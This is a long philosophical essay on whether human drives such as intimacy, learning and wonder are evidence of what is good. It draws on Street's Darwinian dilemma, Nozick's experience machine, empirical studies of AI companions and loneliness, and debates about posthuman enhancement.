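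odds of G after learning D = odds of G before × P(D | G) / P(D | not G)

A drive toward X supports the claim that X is good only if people would be more likely to have the drive if X were good than if it were not. In symbols, the likelihood ratio P(D | G) / P(D | not G) must be greater than 1, where D means that people have the drive and G means that X is good.

Suppose someone thinks the probability that friendship is good in itself is 0.5. They also think that people would have a drive toward friendship with probability 0.6 if it were good and 0.2 if it weren't. The drive is then three times as likely if friendship is good, so observing it changes the odds from even to 3 to 1 and raises the probability that friendship is good to 0.75. If the drive were equally likely in both cases, whether at 0.6 or 0.99, observing it would leave the probability at 0.5. To use the drive as evidence that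 friendship is good, someone must therefore show that people would be less likely to seek friendship if it weren't good, even if they would almost certainly seek it if it were.

| Likelihood ratio | Probability after starting at 0.5 | Probability after starting at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The ratio of 9 could come from two peoples who each provide a ratio of 3, since the ratios for independent pieces of evidence multiply. But if both peoples inherited the drive from the same ancestors, the combined ratio would stay close to 3.

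The probabilities can describe a person's uncertainty about whether friendship is good, instead of other possible worlds. This answers a possible objection that if friendship is good, it is good necessarily, as 7 is necessarily prime, so it makes no sense to ask what people would have sought if it weren't. Similarly, a mathematician who doesn't know whether a large number is prime can still ask how often a computer program wrongly reports that a number is prime.

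### Street's Darwinian dilemma

The philosopher Sharon Street gave an influential argument that, in these terms, implies a ratio of 1. Her target is realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including our desires and considered judgements. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues roughly as follows:

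1. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value.
2. If realism is true, this influence either has some relation to the truth about value or has none.
3. If it has none, most of what people judge to be good probably isn't.
4. If it has some relation, selection must have favoured ancestors who could grasp the truth about value.
5. But science has a better explanation of what people value, which doesn't mention any such truth.
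6. Realists must therefore accept either widespread error or bad science, and it is better to give up realism.

Street thinks that natural selection acted on felt pulls toward certain actions, and that these pulls shaped people's considered judgements. Street points out that a creature that saw an action's danger as a reason to do it would soon run off a cliff. People nearly everywhere think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers and that they should return favours, and chimpanzees also seem to feel some pull toward helping those who have groomed them. If humans had evolved more like lions, a mother might not resent a male for killing her young. Felt pulls are close to drives, so the argument applies to drives at least as directly as to judgements. Street stresses that the evolutionary details are speculative.

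Street says that if selection has no relation to the truth about value, trusting the judgements it shaped is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. The boat might arrive, but only by luck. Street argues that thinking can't reliably correct the course, because we can only test some of our evaluative judgements against others. If selection distorted nearly all of them, we would be using distorted judgements to correct distorted judgements.

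Selection may instead have favoured people who could grasp what is really good. Street calls this the tracking account. She compares it with the adaptive link account, on which evaluative judgements connect a situation with a useful response, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot stove. People who thought they should care for their children left more descendants simply because the thought led them to do so. The adaptive link account needs fewer assumptions. It is also clearer, since it is not obvious how grasping an independent truth about value would help someone survive, as noticing a predator does. And it explains why people favour their own group over outsiders. Many people think on reflection that this is wrong, and if they are right, the tracking account can't explain the tendency as a grasp of the truth.

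Street doesn't use probabilities, but the adaptive link account implies that people would have had the same drives whether or not the objects of those drives were good. In that case, P(D | G) equals P(D | not G), and the drive isn't evidence that its object is good. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* sets out the usual form of debunking arguments, in which natural selection is an "off-track process" with respect to moral truths that hold independently of our minds.

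A ratio of 1 leaves the probability that friendship is good unchanged, so it doesn't follow that friendship is worthless. Street reaches her stronger conclusion, that most of our judgements would be wrong, by adding that people could have valued a vast number of other things. A set of values picked without regard to the truth would include the right ones only by luck. Someone who starts from even odds that friendship is good rejects this, but must then explain where those odds come from. If they come from how obviously good friendship seems, selection shaped that impression too.

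The argument also applies to drives that people learn. According to Street, any cause could replace natural selection in the argument if it influences our values widely enough and explains them better than the tracking account does. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that societies teach people to prize cooperation because societies need it, and this teaching could be such a cause.

### The four drives compared

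Street's argument is a bigger threat to intimacy than to the other three drives. Parents who bonded with their children and foragers who had loyal friends plausibly left more descendants, whether or not such bonds are good. If all peoples inherited the drive for this reason, its universality is not evidence that intimacy is good.

Sterelny and Fraser suggest a way to raise the ratio. They think that moral facts are facts about cooperation and what supports or undermines it. True beliefs about such facts would help people deal with one another, so selection would have favoured them. They claim only a partial vindication of moral beliefs, because selection for true beliefs is just one of many influences on moral thought. Street's general objection to theories of this kind is that we can work out which natural facts goodness consists in only by relying on judgements that selection has already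 shaped. Sterelny and Fraser's theory would also cover only part of intimacy. It might explain why a reliable friend is good, but only in the way that a reliable business partner is.

Selection can explain much of the drive toward learning. Animals gain from knowing that a predator is near, but Street points out that most would gain nothing from detecting electromagnetic waves of the lowest frequencies, and the ability would use energy. People delight in knowledge that seems just as useless. But a child can't tell in advance which facts will be useful, so a child who enjoys finding things out will learn more of the useful ones too.

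Learning has one defence that the other drives lack. Street asks her readers to believe something because the evidence supports it. If her argument undermines realism about reasons for action, it may also undermine realism about reasons for belief, which many philosophers find much harder to give up. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a seminar handout, describes this as a common response. Street thinks her argument also applies to reasons for belief. Even if the response succeeds, it doesn't show that learning is worthwhile. Someone who has counted 412 blades of grass in a plot has an excellent reason to believe there are 412, but may have had no reason to count them.

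The drive toward experience is also fairly easy to explain. People who liked to explore found food and water, and people who enjoyed ripe fruit ate better. Street also doubts that pleasure is good independently of our attitudes. She proposes that a sensation is a pleasure only if the creature having it is already inclined to treat it as a reason to have more of it. The warmth of the sun would then be good for a sunbather partly because he is drawn to it. A realist could agree and still hold, as an independent truth, that such sensations are good for those who have them. But this would defend only the pleasant part of experience, and people also seek cold swims and steep climbs that hurt.

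Wonder might be an exception, because researchers don't agree on what it was for. In 2003 Keltner and another psychologist, Jonathan Haidt, suggested that awe began as a feeling of low-ranking people toward powerful leaders and later extended to vast things such as mountains. If they are right, wonder developed out of submission, which is awkward for anyone who wants to keep wonder and exclude domination. Others think awe helps people revise their picture of the world when something doesn't fit it. Wonder may also have had no function and been a side effect of having a large brain.

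A defender might hope that wonder escapes the argument if selection didn't favour it. Street considers a similar idea, that the ability to recognise value is a by-product of some other ability, as the ability to do astrophysics presumably is. She answers that something so specialised is no more likely to arise by accident than an eye. Wonder could be much cruder, and so more likely to arise by accident. But people feel wonder at floods, cathedrals and parades of missiles, so it isn't a very reliable guide to what is good.

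The human drive to seek wonder is weak evidence that wonder is good, even if we don't know where the drive came from. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone gives a probability of 0.8 to explanations on which people would seek wonder with probability 0.3 whether or not it was good. They give the remaining 0.2 to the idea that people respond to real worth, and so would seek wonder with probability 0.9 if it was good and 0.1 if it wasn't. The overall probability of the drive is then 0.42 if wonder is good (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9) and 0.26 if it isn't (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1). The ratio is about 1.6, so the drive raises the probability that wonder is good from 0.5 to 0.62. This increase depends entirely on the 0.2 given to the idea that people respond to real worth, and anyone who can't explain how people would detect real worth should probably use a much lower figure. It is also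 less certain that people everywhere seek wonder than that they seek company.

### Realist replies

Some realists defend the tracking account. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) argues that the three main objections to it are flawed. If selection did favour people who could tell what was good, the ratio would be above 1 and Mill's comparison with eyesight would be fair.

David Enoch does without tracking. In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010), he tries to explain how our evaluative beliefs could match evaluative truths that have no effect on anything. Two clocks can agree although neither affects the other, because somebody set both. Enoch looks for a third factor of this kind, and finds it in the goodness of survival. Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), a philosophy blog, explains the argument, which runs roughly like this:

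1. Survival is usually good, perhaps only because it makes other good things possible.
2. Natural selection favours whatever helps creatures survive and reproduce.
3. It therefore led people to value things that promote survival.
4. Since survival is good, what people value tends to be good too.

An obvious objection is that selection would have led people to think survival is good whether or not it is. Enoch replies that he has at least reduced many puzzling coincidences to one. If that coincidence has no explanation, realism loses some plausibility, but it may still be more plausible than its rivals. He adds that other abilities shaped by evolution, such as mathematical reasoning, must also depend partly on luck. He only has to explain a loose match between people's judgements and the truth, because no realist thinks people are always right. If those judgements began even slightly more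 accurate than chance, people could improve them by removing inconsistencies and drawing analogies. This would answer Street's point about contaminated tools.

Someone who grants that survival is good can put the ratio above 1. A drive toward company suggests that company helped our ancestors survive, and things that help people survive are probably good more often than things that don't. On this account, the drive toward intimacy is stronger evidence than the drive toward wonder, because intimacy has a clear link to survival and nobody knows whether wonder has one.

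But the evidence then mostly concerns instrumental goods. If friendship is good because it helps people survive, people in the comfortable future don't need it, since machines keep them alive. Enoch's account allows that friendship may also be good in itself, but a link with survival gives little reason to think so. The same reasoning would favour hostility to outsiders, which spread in Choi and Bowles's simulation because it helped groups win wars. Enoch can treat this hostility as an exception, since the match is only loose, but he needs some other judgement to identify it as one.

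Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, gives a similar reply that starts from pleasure instead of survival. If pleasure is good, selection led people to value something good, so it is related to the truth about value. If pleasure isn't good, realists can accept that selection had no relation to the truth and that many of our judgements are wrong. He concludes that the dilemma adds nothing to realists' existing worries about knowledge. Someone already confident that pleasure is good can stay confident, and can count people's attraction to friendship as some evidence that friendship is good, since people tend to seek what they enjoy. But the confidence about pleasure must come from something other than the drives, and the same reasoning would also support comfort.

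Timothy Williamson thinks that we know many independent truths about value, and he replies to one of Street's criticisms. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, which discusses Williamson's 2025 book, Clarke-Doane (2026) objects that knowing what we ought to do, in this factual sense, still doesn't settle what to do. If so, people would still have to decide how far to follow the drives, even if the ratio were very high.

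### Value that depends on valuers

Street herself holds that value depends on the creatures who value things. Before life began, she writes, nothing was valuable. She illustrates this with a theory that a person has a reason to do something if they would still think so after testing all their evaluative judgements against one another. On this theory, breaking a bone is bad because natural selection led people to think it bad, and this judgement survives the test.

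On Street's view, people are drawn to what is good because their drives help to make it good, so the drives are more than evidence. This brings back the problem that people with no wish to learn, even after reflection, lose nothing when their schools close. Likewise, an aristocrat who still wants to rule his tenants after examining all his judgements has a reason to rule them. Street does allow for mistakes, but only by the standard of a person's own judgements. A man who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment is wrong if that idea wouldn't survive scrutiny by his other judgements.

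Ideal-adviser theories also make value depend on attitudes, but only on those a person would have in better conditions. In 1986 Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person is what they would want their actual self to want if they were fully informed and reasoned without error. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want the sick Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. Street classes this theory as antirealist, because a person's good would change if their informed wishes changed.

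It matters that the informed Lonnie gives advice instead of choosing for himself. Somebody who already knew everything would have no use for a geology course, and perhaps nothing would astonish them. But they could still want their ignorant self to want to learn, so the theory can count learning and wonder as good for ordinary people.

In David Lewis's version, from *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), something is a value for a group of people if they would be disposed to want to want it after imagining it as fully as possible. Lewis required wanting to want it, rather than just wanting it, because people can have desires they would rather not have, as an addict may. He accepted that people who had fully imagined the same thing might still respond differently, in which case it could be a value for one group but not for another.

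For Railton and Lewis, a drive is evidence of what people would want in better conditions. Most people who have had close friends go on wanting them, and it is reasonable to expect that they still would with more information. A drive should count for more when the person knows its object well. Much of Street's argument is also weaker on this view, because an adviser starts from the drives people have, however they got them. The origin of a drive would matter only if learning about it changed what the adviser wanted, as in the test of reflective endorsement. This view makes drives more useful as evidence than Enoch's does, because they can be evidence of more than what promotes survival.

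The theory's weakness is that a fully informed adviser may be impossible. Suppose the adviser has to compare life in an isolated religious community with a life of travel. Part of life in the community is never having known anything else, and an adviser who remembers travelling can't experience that. Philosophers such as David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised difficulties of this kind in the 1990s. A more ordinary adviser, who had tried several kinds of life and thought about them, could exist. But two such advisers might disagree about whether a comfortable life without much learning is worth having, and the theory gives no way to decide which of them to believe.

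### The human standpoint

In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), Bernard Williams argues that people who want the universe to confirm their values are confused. He begins with the old belief that human beings have a definite importance in the scheme of things, which many Renaissance writers thought was high. Bertrand Russell wrote about how tiny and short-lived we are, as if our importance were very low. Williams thinks Russell makes the same mistake, because we can't be unimportant by a cosmic standard if no such standard exists. Human activities matter from our point of view, and if the cosmic one is an illusion, there is "no other point of view except ours" from which they could matter or not matter.

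Some utilitarians imagine an ideal observer who takes in all the suffering in the world impartially, and treat our special concern for human beings as a prejudice that this observer would correct. Williams thinks that taking in every creature's suffering at once would be unbearable even for a few seconds, and that anyone who acted on the experience would destroy the planet if they could. He concludes that we care unequally because we couldn't stay sane otherwise. This objection doesn't apply to Railton's adviser, who only has to consider what is good for one person and starts from that person's own desires.

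Williams lists wonder among the ways people respond to the world, along with joy, sympathy, disgust and horror. He thinks we can reflect on these responses and change them to some extent, but we can't judge them by any standard outside human life. If he is right, Street's argument does little to discredit the drives. A ratio of 1 would mean only that they are not evidence of a kind of goodness independent of us, and on his view we never needed that kind.

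The human standpoint allows many different views. *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, a set of critical course notes, points out that someone who thinks humans matter no more than other species also makes that judgement as a human. The same is true of someone who prefers comfort to wonder, or conquest to friendship. Williams gives a reason to stop seeking outside approval of the four drives, but no reason to choose them over other human drives.

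Williams also leaves open whether people could ever set the human standpoint aside. He imagines kind, fair-minded aliens with much more experience of running peaceful societies, who want to rid us of our prejudices and some other peculiarities. Some humans might agree on principle, using arguments the aliens also accept. Williams warns that the same arguments might support removing humanity altogether if the aliens decided that we would never improve. At that point, he thinks, the only question left is which side we are on. Such loyalty could explain why people would defend their capacity for wonder if someone tried to take it away. But it gives them no way to judge between two fully human futures, such as the comfortable one and the harder one.

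## Satisfying a drive without getting its object

People in the comfortable future don't feel lonely, because their household programs make pleasant conversation, but few of them could name a friend. They have the feeling that friends usually bring without friendship itself, the object of their drive toward intimacy. For most of history this difference hardly mattered, because the surest way to get the feeling was to have a friend. If a technology can supply the feeling alone, people can be more satisfied while having less of what they were seeking.

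### Exaggerated stimuli

In the mid-twentieth century, the biologist Niko Tinbergen showed that animals can satisfy a drive without getting its object. Many animals respond to one or two features of a thing rather than to the whole, and Tinbergen made dummies that exaggerated those features. Birds preferred giant, bright blue plaster eggs to their own. Herring gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food, pecked more at a thin red stick with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. Biologists call such dummies supernormal stimuli.

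A preference for big, bright eggs served birds well as long as every egg they met was real. It can also lead a bird to sit on a plaster egg that will never hatch, and the bird may be quite content doing so.

The psychologist Deirdre Barrett argued in her 2010 book *Supernormal Stimuli* that people make the same mistake, because our instincts for food, sex and territory evolved for life on the savannah. Junk food and pornography are the usual examples. A doughnut is sweeter than any fruit, but it does provide sugar and fat. Pornography is closer to the plaster egg, since the viewer has no partner. A person can therefore respond to an exaggerated cue and still get the object, but not in every case. People can also know that they are responding to a substitute, though knowing this doesn't always change what they do.

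### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could do this to a whole human life. In the passage that Philosophy Break's *Does Nozick's Experience Machine Refute Hedonism?* quotes, scientists use electrodes to give you whatever experiences you like, such as meeting a new friend or finishing a brilliant novel. You choose the experiences in advance, then float in a tank for life, believing that everything is really happening. Nozick thought most people would refuse. The usual argument from this runs roughly as follows:

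1. If only the way a life feels from the inside mattered to how well it goes, a life in the machine would be better for a person than almost any real one.
2. Even if they ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality.
3. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. What the vast majority of reasonable people value for its own sake is probably good for people.
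5. Something other than the way a life feels therefore matters to how well it goes.

The second and third premises follow *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018), which also sets out objections to both. The fourth, like Mill's proof, treats what people want as evidence of what is good, so Street's objection applies to it too. But a defender of the four drives can use the second and third premises for the smaller purpose of showing that people want friends and true answers, not just the feeling of having them. If most people would gladly enter the tank, the difference between a drive's object and its satisfaction would matter to few people outside philosophy.

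### What people choose

Several researchers have since asked people whether they would choose the experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) asked 79 first-year students, and 66 preferred reality. In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 71 per cent refused the machine, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. Participants were more willing to take a pill with a similar effect, so people may partly be objecting to the tank and the electrodes.

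In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine being told that their whole lives so far had been a computer program, and to say whether they would like to be unplugged. He divided them into three groups of 24. He told one group nothing about their real lives, another that they were really rich artists in Monaco, and the last that they were really in a maximum-security prison.

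Weijers asked other students to advise a stranger called Boris. In one version, Boris had an ordinary life and was offered a permanent place in a machine. In the other, he had just learned that he had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so neither was more familiar to him.

| The choice | People asked | Chose or advised reality |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the machine for life | 79 | 84% |
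| Leave the machine for an unknown real life | 24 | 54% |
| Leave it for life as a rich artist | 24 | 50% |
| Leave it for prison | 24 | 13% |
| Boris, who has an ordinary life | 93 | 52% |
| Boris, who has spent half his life in each | 124 | 40% |

De Brigard attributes his results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. On this view, people refuse the machine because they are used to the life they have, and they would keep a simulated life for the same reason. Weijers concludes that his least biased version of the thought experiment, the half-and-half story, gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experience matters.

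Familiarity clearly has some effect, but it can't explain everything. If people simply stayed wherever they were, about as many should have stayed in the machine as stayed in reality. Yet more than half of the students who knew nothing about their real lives chose to leave the machine, along with everyone and everything they had known. Some may have been curious about life outside or angry at being deceived, but someone who wanted only pleasant experiences would have had little reason to leave. The group was small, though, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

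The people who chose to stay are also poor evidence for hedonism. In a 2011 critique of De Brigard's experiments, Basil Smith pointed out that anyone who leaves the machine in these stories loses the friends and family they think they have. When Smith stressed that people would have to start life again, 71 per cent of a more varied group chose to stay, compared with 59 per cent of De Brigard's students in a similar version. A woman who stays because she can't bear to lose her husband wants him in particular, even after learning that he was never there. If she wanted only pleasant feelings, the programmers could give her equally pleasant ones with somebody else.

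Some people also seem willing to advise a stranger to enter the machine even though they would refuse it themselves. They may hesitate to impose their own love of reality on someone else, or their judgment may be biased. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* reports evidence that professional philosophers are not immune to such biases.

In 2016, the philosopher Eden Lin proposed a comparison that avoids this problem because nobody has to choose or move. Two women have exactly the same experiences from birth to death, but one has a husband and children who love her and the other is in a tank. A hedonist must say that their lives are equally good for them. Many people find this hard to believe, and familiarity can't be the reason, since they aren't judging their own lives. The comparison still relies on intuition, but one much less open to other explanations than Nozick's. It supports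 a defender of the four drives better than the percentages do.

### AI companions

Nobody has built Nozick's machine, but companies already sell programs for friendship and romance, usually called AI companions. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found that these programs can relieve loneliness for a while. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to a person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale after talking to either the chatbot or the person. The effects were small (about a quarter of a standard deviation), and only 54 people in the analysis had knowingly talked to the chatbot. The researchers excluded about half of their recruits for failing a comprehension check, but report similar results with them included.

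In a longer experiment, 314 people talked to a chatbot companion every day for a week. On average, they were 6 points less lonely after a session than before it. Their loneliness also fell gradually over the week, but so did the loneliness of 362 people who only filled in a questionnaire. The conversations therefore brought some relief, but there is little sign that it accumulated. More people also dropped out of the chatbot group (23 per cent) than the questionnaire group (14 per cent).

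De Freitas and colleagues then compared an AI companion with an unemotional assistant built on the same language model. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, apparently because the companion made people feel heard, which the researchers define as perceiving that another individual truly understands one's thoughts and feelings. They also write that these programs can't feel concern or care. If they are right, people felt heard although nobody was listening, so a drive was satisfied without its object, as Nozick imagined.

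The feeling of connection a chatbot gives may not last. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) had 296 new university students text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or write a short journal entry every day for two weeks. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and Sam did no better than the journal. The psychologist Nicholas Epley, quoted in Fortune (2026), thinks a chatbot can't provide the "sense of being known by another person". But students could also meet the person they texted, so the difference may come partly from what happened after the texting.

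The most informative trial measured how much people liked an AI model separately from how much they wanted more of it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to openly seeking a relationship, and randomly assigned people to them.

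On a 100-point scale, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. The feeling of being understood also declined over the month. But people with relationship-seeking versions reported more sadness when conversations ended and more intention to seek AI companionship in future, each by about 6 points. Nearly a quarter of all participants came to want their program more while liking it less. This pattern was more common with the relationship-seeking versions, by roughly one extra person in 23. After a month, relationship-seeking AI had made no measurable difference to people's social health, a combined measure of loneliness and social connection (0.04 standard deviations, 95 per cent interval −0.02 to 0.10).

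These results only partly match Tinbergen's findings in birds. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) predicts that companions should provoke an unusually strong attachment and urge to care for someone. Kirk and colleagues found more attachment, but it was strongest with moderately relationship-seeking versions, and the most extreme version put people off. The sadness also rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose their program, and people can be sad to lose things that are good for them. The trial used a much smaller model than the leading commercial ones, so people might keep liking better programs for longer.

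### Whether companions replace friends

Most of these trials measure loneliness, which is a feeling, so a program could get a perfect result by eliminating that feeling without being a friend to anyone. Some researchers have also measured contact with other people, which is closer to the object of the drive toward intimacy.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 people who were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. On average, participants were slightly less lonely by the end but also socialized slightly less with other people. No group went without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could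 explain both changes.

People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier (a regression coefficient of 0.03), saw less of other people (−0.05) and depended on it more emotionally (0.10), after adjusting for their starting levels. But Fang and colleagues didn't assign how long people used it, and people whose social lives were getting worse may have chatted more. The researchers did assign topics at random, and people given personal topics became slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who chose their own topics.

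*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Continued use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently through less contact with people. This is weak evidence that the companions caused the lower well-being, because the study had no random assignment and nearly two thirds of the users were missing from the second survey.

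In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group (by 0.10 standard deviations) and saw more people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after the break ended. Some had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues when they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT.

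Most of these people had used ChatGPT for work and information, not companionship. A program that answers questions well can reduce contact between people by removing a reason to call someone. However, the effect was small, participants knew which group they were in, and more of the one-day group dropped out. People willing to give up AI for 40 dollars a week may also have little need for it.

AI companions seem to attract some people by leaving out the difficult parts of a relationship. In interviews for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), young adults said they valued partners who were always available, demanded little effort and spared them the guilt of burdening friends. One called the relationship "mostly one-sided". A human friend sometimes needs help at an inconvenient time, such as a lift to the hospital. If being needed is part of intimacy, these users may like their companions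 partly because that part is missing.

### Shallow and deep wonder

Schneider and others similarly complain that screens and packaged experiences give people only a shallow form of wonder. The complaint could mean that the feeling is weaker, or that it is just as strong but prompts no further interest, so the viewer says "wow" and looks at something else.

The evidence for either claim is thin. Psychologists often use film clips of mountains or space to produce awe in the laboratory, so screens can produce some awe. Bai and colleagues' study at Yosemite doesn't help, because it didn't compare the valley with a film of it. To find out whether filmed wonders have less lasting effect than real ones, researchers would have to follow people for months or years and record, for example, who bought a telescope. Such studies are hard to find.

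A screen doesn't necessarily remove the object of wonder. Astronomers see most of what they study on screens, and the nebulae in their pictures are real. An invented film of a whale leaping over a lighthouse may be just as thrilling, but no whale has done it. A viewer who knows this can still admire the film, but one who is fooled has wondered at an event that never happened and now believes something false about whales. Depth of wonder seems to depend less on the equipment than on whether the picture shows something real that a curious person could learn more about.

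### Counting only the objects

One way to repair the standard is to judge futures only by how fully people get the objects of their drives, regardless of how satisfied they feel. Nozick's experience machine does very badly by this measure, because the person in the tank has no friends and has climbed no hills, whatever they believe. They could still learn some geometry, since a proof is just as sound in a tank. If thousands of tanks shared one simulated world, the people in them could also have real friends, but they still wouldn't be climbing real hills.

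The rule also explains why some virtual worlds are better than others. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) describes users finding meaning in simulated experiences in Second Life, an online world where people meet through invented characters. But real people control many of those characters, so a friendship between two users has a real object, another person, even if the place where they meet is simulated.

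A rule that also counts satisfaction, but only when the object is present, is more plausible than one that ignores feelings altogether. A man whose depression stops him from enjoying his friends has the object of intimacy without the satisfaction, and his life would be better with both.

Either rule requires deciding what the object of intimacy is, and AI companions make that decision difficult. If only humans count, AI companions fail by definition. But people also love their dogs, and a dog isn't a fake substitute like the plaster egg, even though it can't understand most of what its owner says.

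If anything that behaves like a friend counts as one, AI companions may qualify, at least when they remember what people tell them and respond kindly. But the simulated friends in Nozick's experience machine also behave like friends, so the machine would supply real intimacy, and the repaired standard would no longer rule it out.

A third answer is that the object must be a being with experiences of its own that can know and care about a particular person. This includes dogs, in their way. It excludes the characters in the tank if they are only patterns of stimulation, and AI companions only if they have no experiences. De Freitas and colleagues assume that AI companions have none, and so does Epley, who told an interviewer that "there's nothing there". This may well be true, but trials that measure users' loneliness can't establish it.

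Users can't tell by introspection whether an AI feels anything, either. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with relationship-seeking versions increased people's belief that AI is really conscious by about 5 points out of 100. Every version was the same model with its manner adjusted, so people were probably responding to its warmth, which is a poor guide to whether it has feelings. A company could therefore strengthen its customers' belief that they have found a real friend by making the program a little friendlier, without giving them any better reason to believe it.

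Even a conscious program might not be a friend, because it might not care about the person it is talking to or might be unable to refuse or leave. The comfortable future is hard to judge because its people would feel equally content whether their household programs were an unfamiliar kind of company or they were talking to nobody.

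## Technologies that change human drives

People in the comfortable future lose their curiosity because nothing in their lives requires it. Other technologies could change curiosity directly, through genes, drugs or brain implants. The transfer premise requires the four drives to remain a correct standard for people altered in this way. Human descendants should be the easiest case, since the first of them would start out with human drives. But writers who appeal to similar drives disagree about whether anyone should make such changes.

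### Opposite conclusions from similar drives

In *Letter from Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) writes as one of the reader's possible future selves. He asks the reader to remember their best moment, perhaps falling in love or talking with someone on a terrace under the stars. He says that moment compares to life in utopia as the word "sun" written in yellow ink compares to the actual sun. To reach utopia, he argues, people would have to defeat ageing and most other causes of death, expand their minds beyond those of any genius so far, and redesign their brains to feel far more joy.

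Toby Ord makes a similar case in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. He thinks our best moments show that life can be far better than it usually is. Ord notes that finches see ultraviolet colours and bats find their way by echo. Mice know almost nothing of music or humour, and he asks which experiences are just as far beyond us. He expects that humanity would have to become more than it is now to reach its full potential, but he wants people to reflect for a long time before making irreversible changes.

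The political scientist Francis Fukuyama draws the opposite conclusion in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). He thinks human dignity rests on a whole made up of reason, moral choice, sociability and a characteristic range of emotions, and that changing one part may damage the rest. Bostrom's *In defense of posthuman dignity* (2005) counts him among the "bioconservatives", who generally oppose using technology to modify human nature.

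The neuroscientist Erik Hoel also wants humanity to stay human. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he describes the plaster casts of people who died at Pompeii holding hands or sheltering their children, and says nobody should cut the thread between them and us.

Pope Leo XIV takes the same side in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, or papal letter on Catholic teaching, signed on 15 May 2026. Catholic World Report's *Full Text of Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) describes it as developing the Church's social teaching in light of artificial intelligence. In paragraph 85, Leo judges innovations by whether they make people "more humane and fraternal". Fraternity is closer to care than to intimacy, because it extends to strangers. Bostrom's letter also ends by asking for "life that is truly humane", but he and Leo disagree about whether people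 need to remain human for the word to apply to them.

Bostrom and Ord want people to follow the drives further than a human brain allows. Fukuyama, Hoel and Leo treat the drives as part of a way of life that people could lose by altering themselves too much. The list of four drives doesn't settle this dispute, because it includes what people seek but doesn't specify how much of it they should have or what kind of creature they should be.

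The two sides disagree less about long life than about altered minds. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity far beyond what any present human can reach without new technology. The capacities it considers are healthspan (the capacity to stay healthy and active), cognition and emotion. A woman still vigorous at 300 would therefore be posthuman, but Hoel would accept her as long as Shakespeare meant something to her.

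Even small changes to the mind can satisfy one drive while frustrating another. Bostrom imagines someone in the early stages of enhancement, still within the normal human range. He plays in a jazz band instead of watching four hours of television a day. He also stops spending weekends in the pub with his old friends, who talk about football, and finds new friends with weightier interests. Bostrom says this life has improved by any reasonable criteria. It probably has if judged by the drive toward learning. But the man dropped his old friends because he had become cleverer than they are, and judged by the drive toward intimacy, both he and they have lost something.

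### What our best moments can show

Bostrom and Ord treat a person's best moment as a small sample of much better lives. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some moments in a human life are far better than ordinary ones.
2. This difference depends partly on the state of the brain, which technology could change.
3. It would be a strange coincidence if human brains already allowed the best lives there could be.
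4. People with altered brains could therefore probably live much better lives.

Bostrom supports the third step by comparing the ways of living open to present humans with those open to posthumans. Posthumans would have vastly more, so he sees no reason to assume that the best ones are all open to present humans. He imagines a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and a sea, and concludes that so much land must contain great riches.

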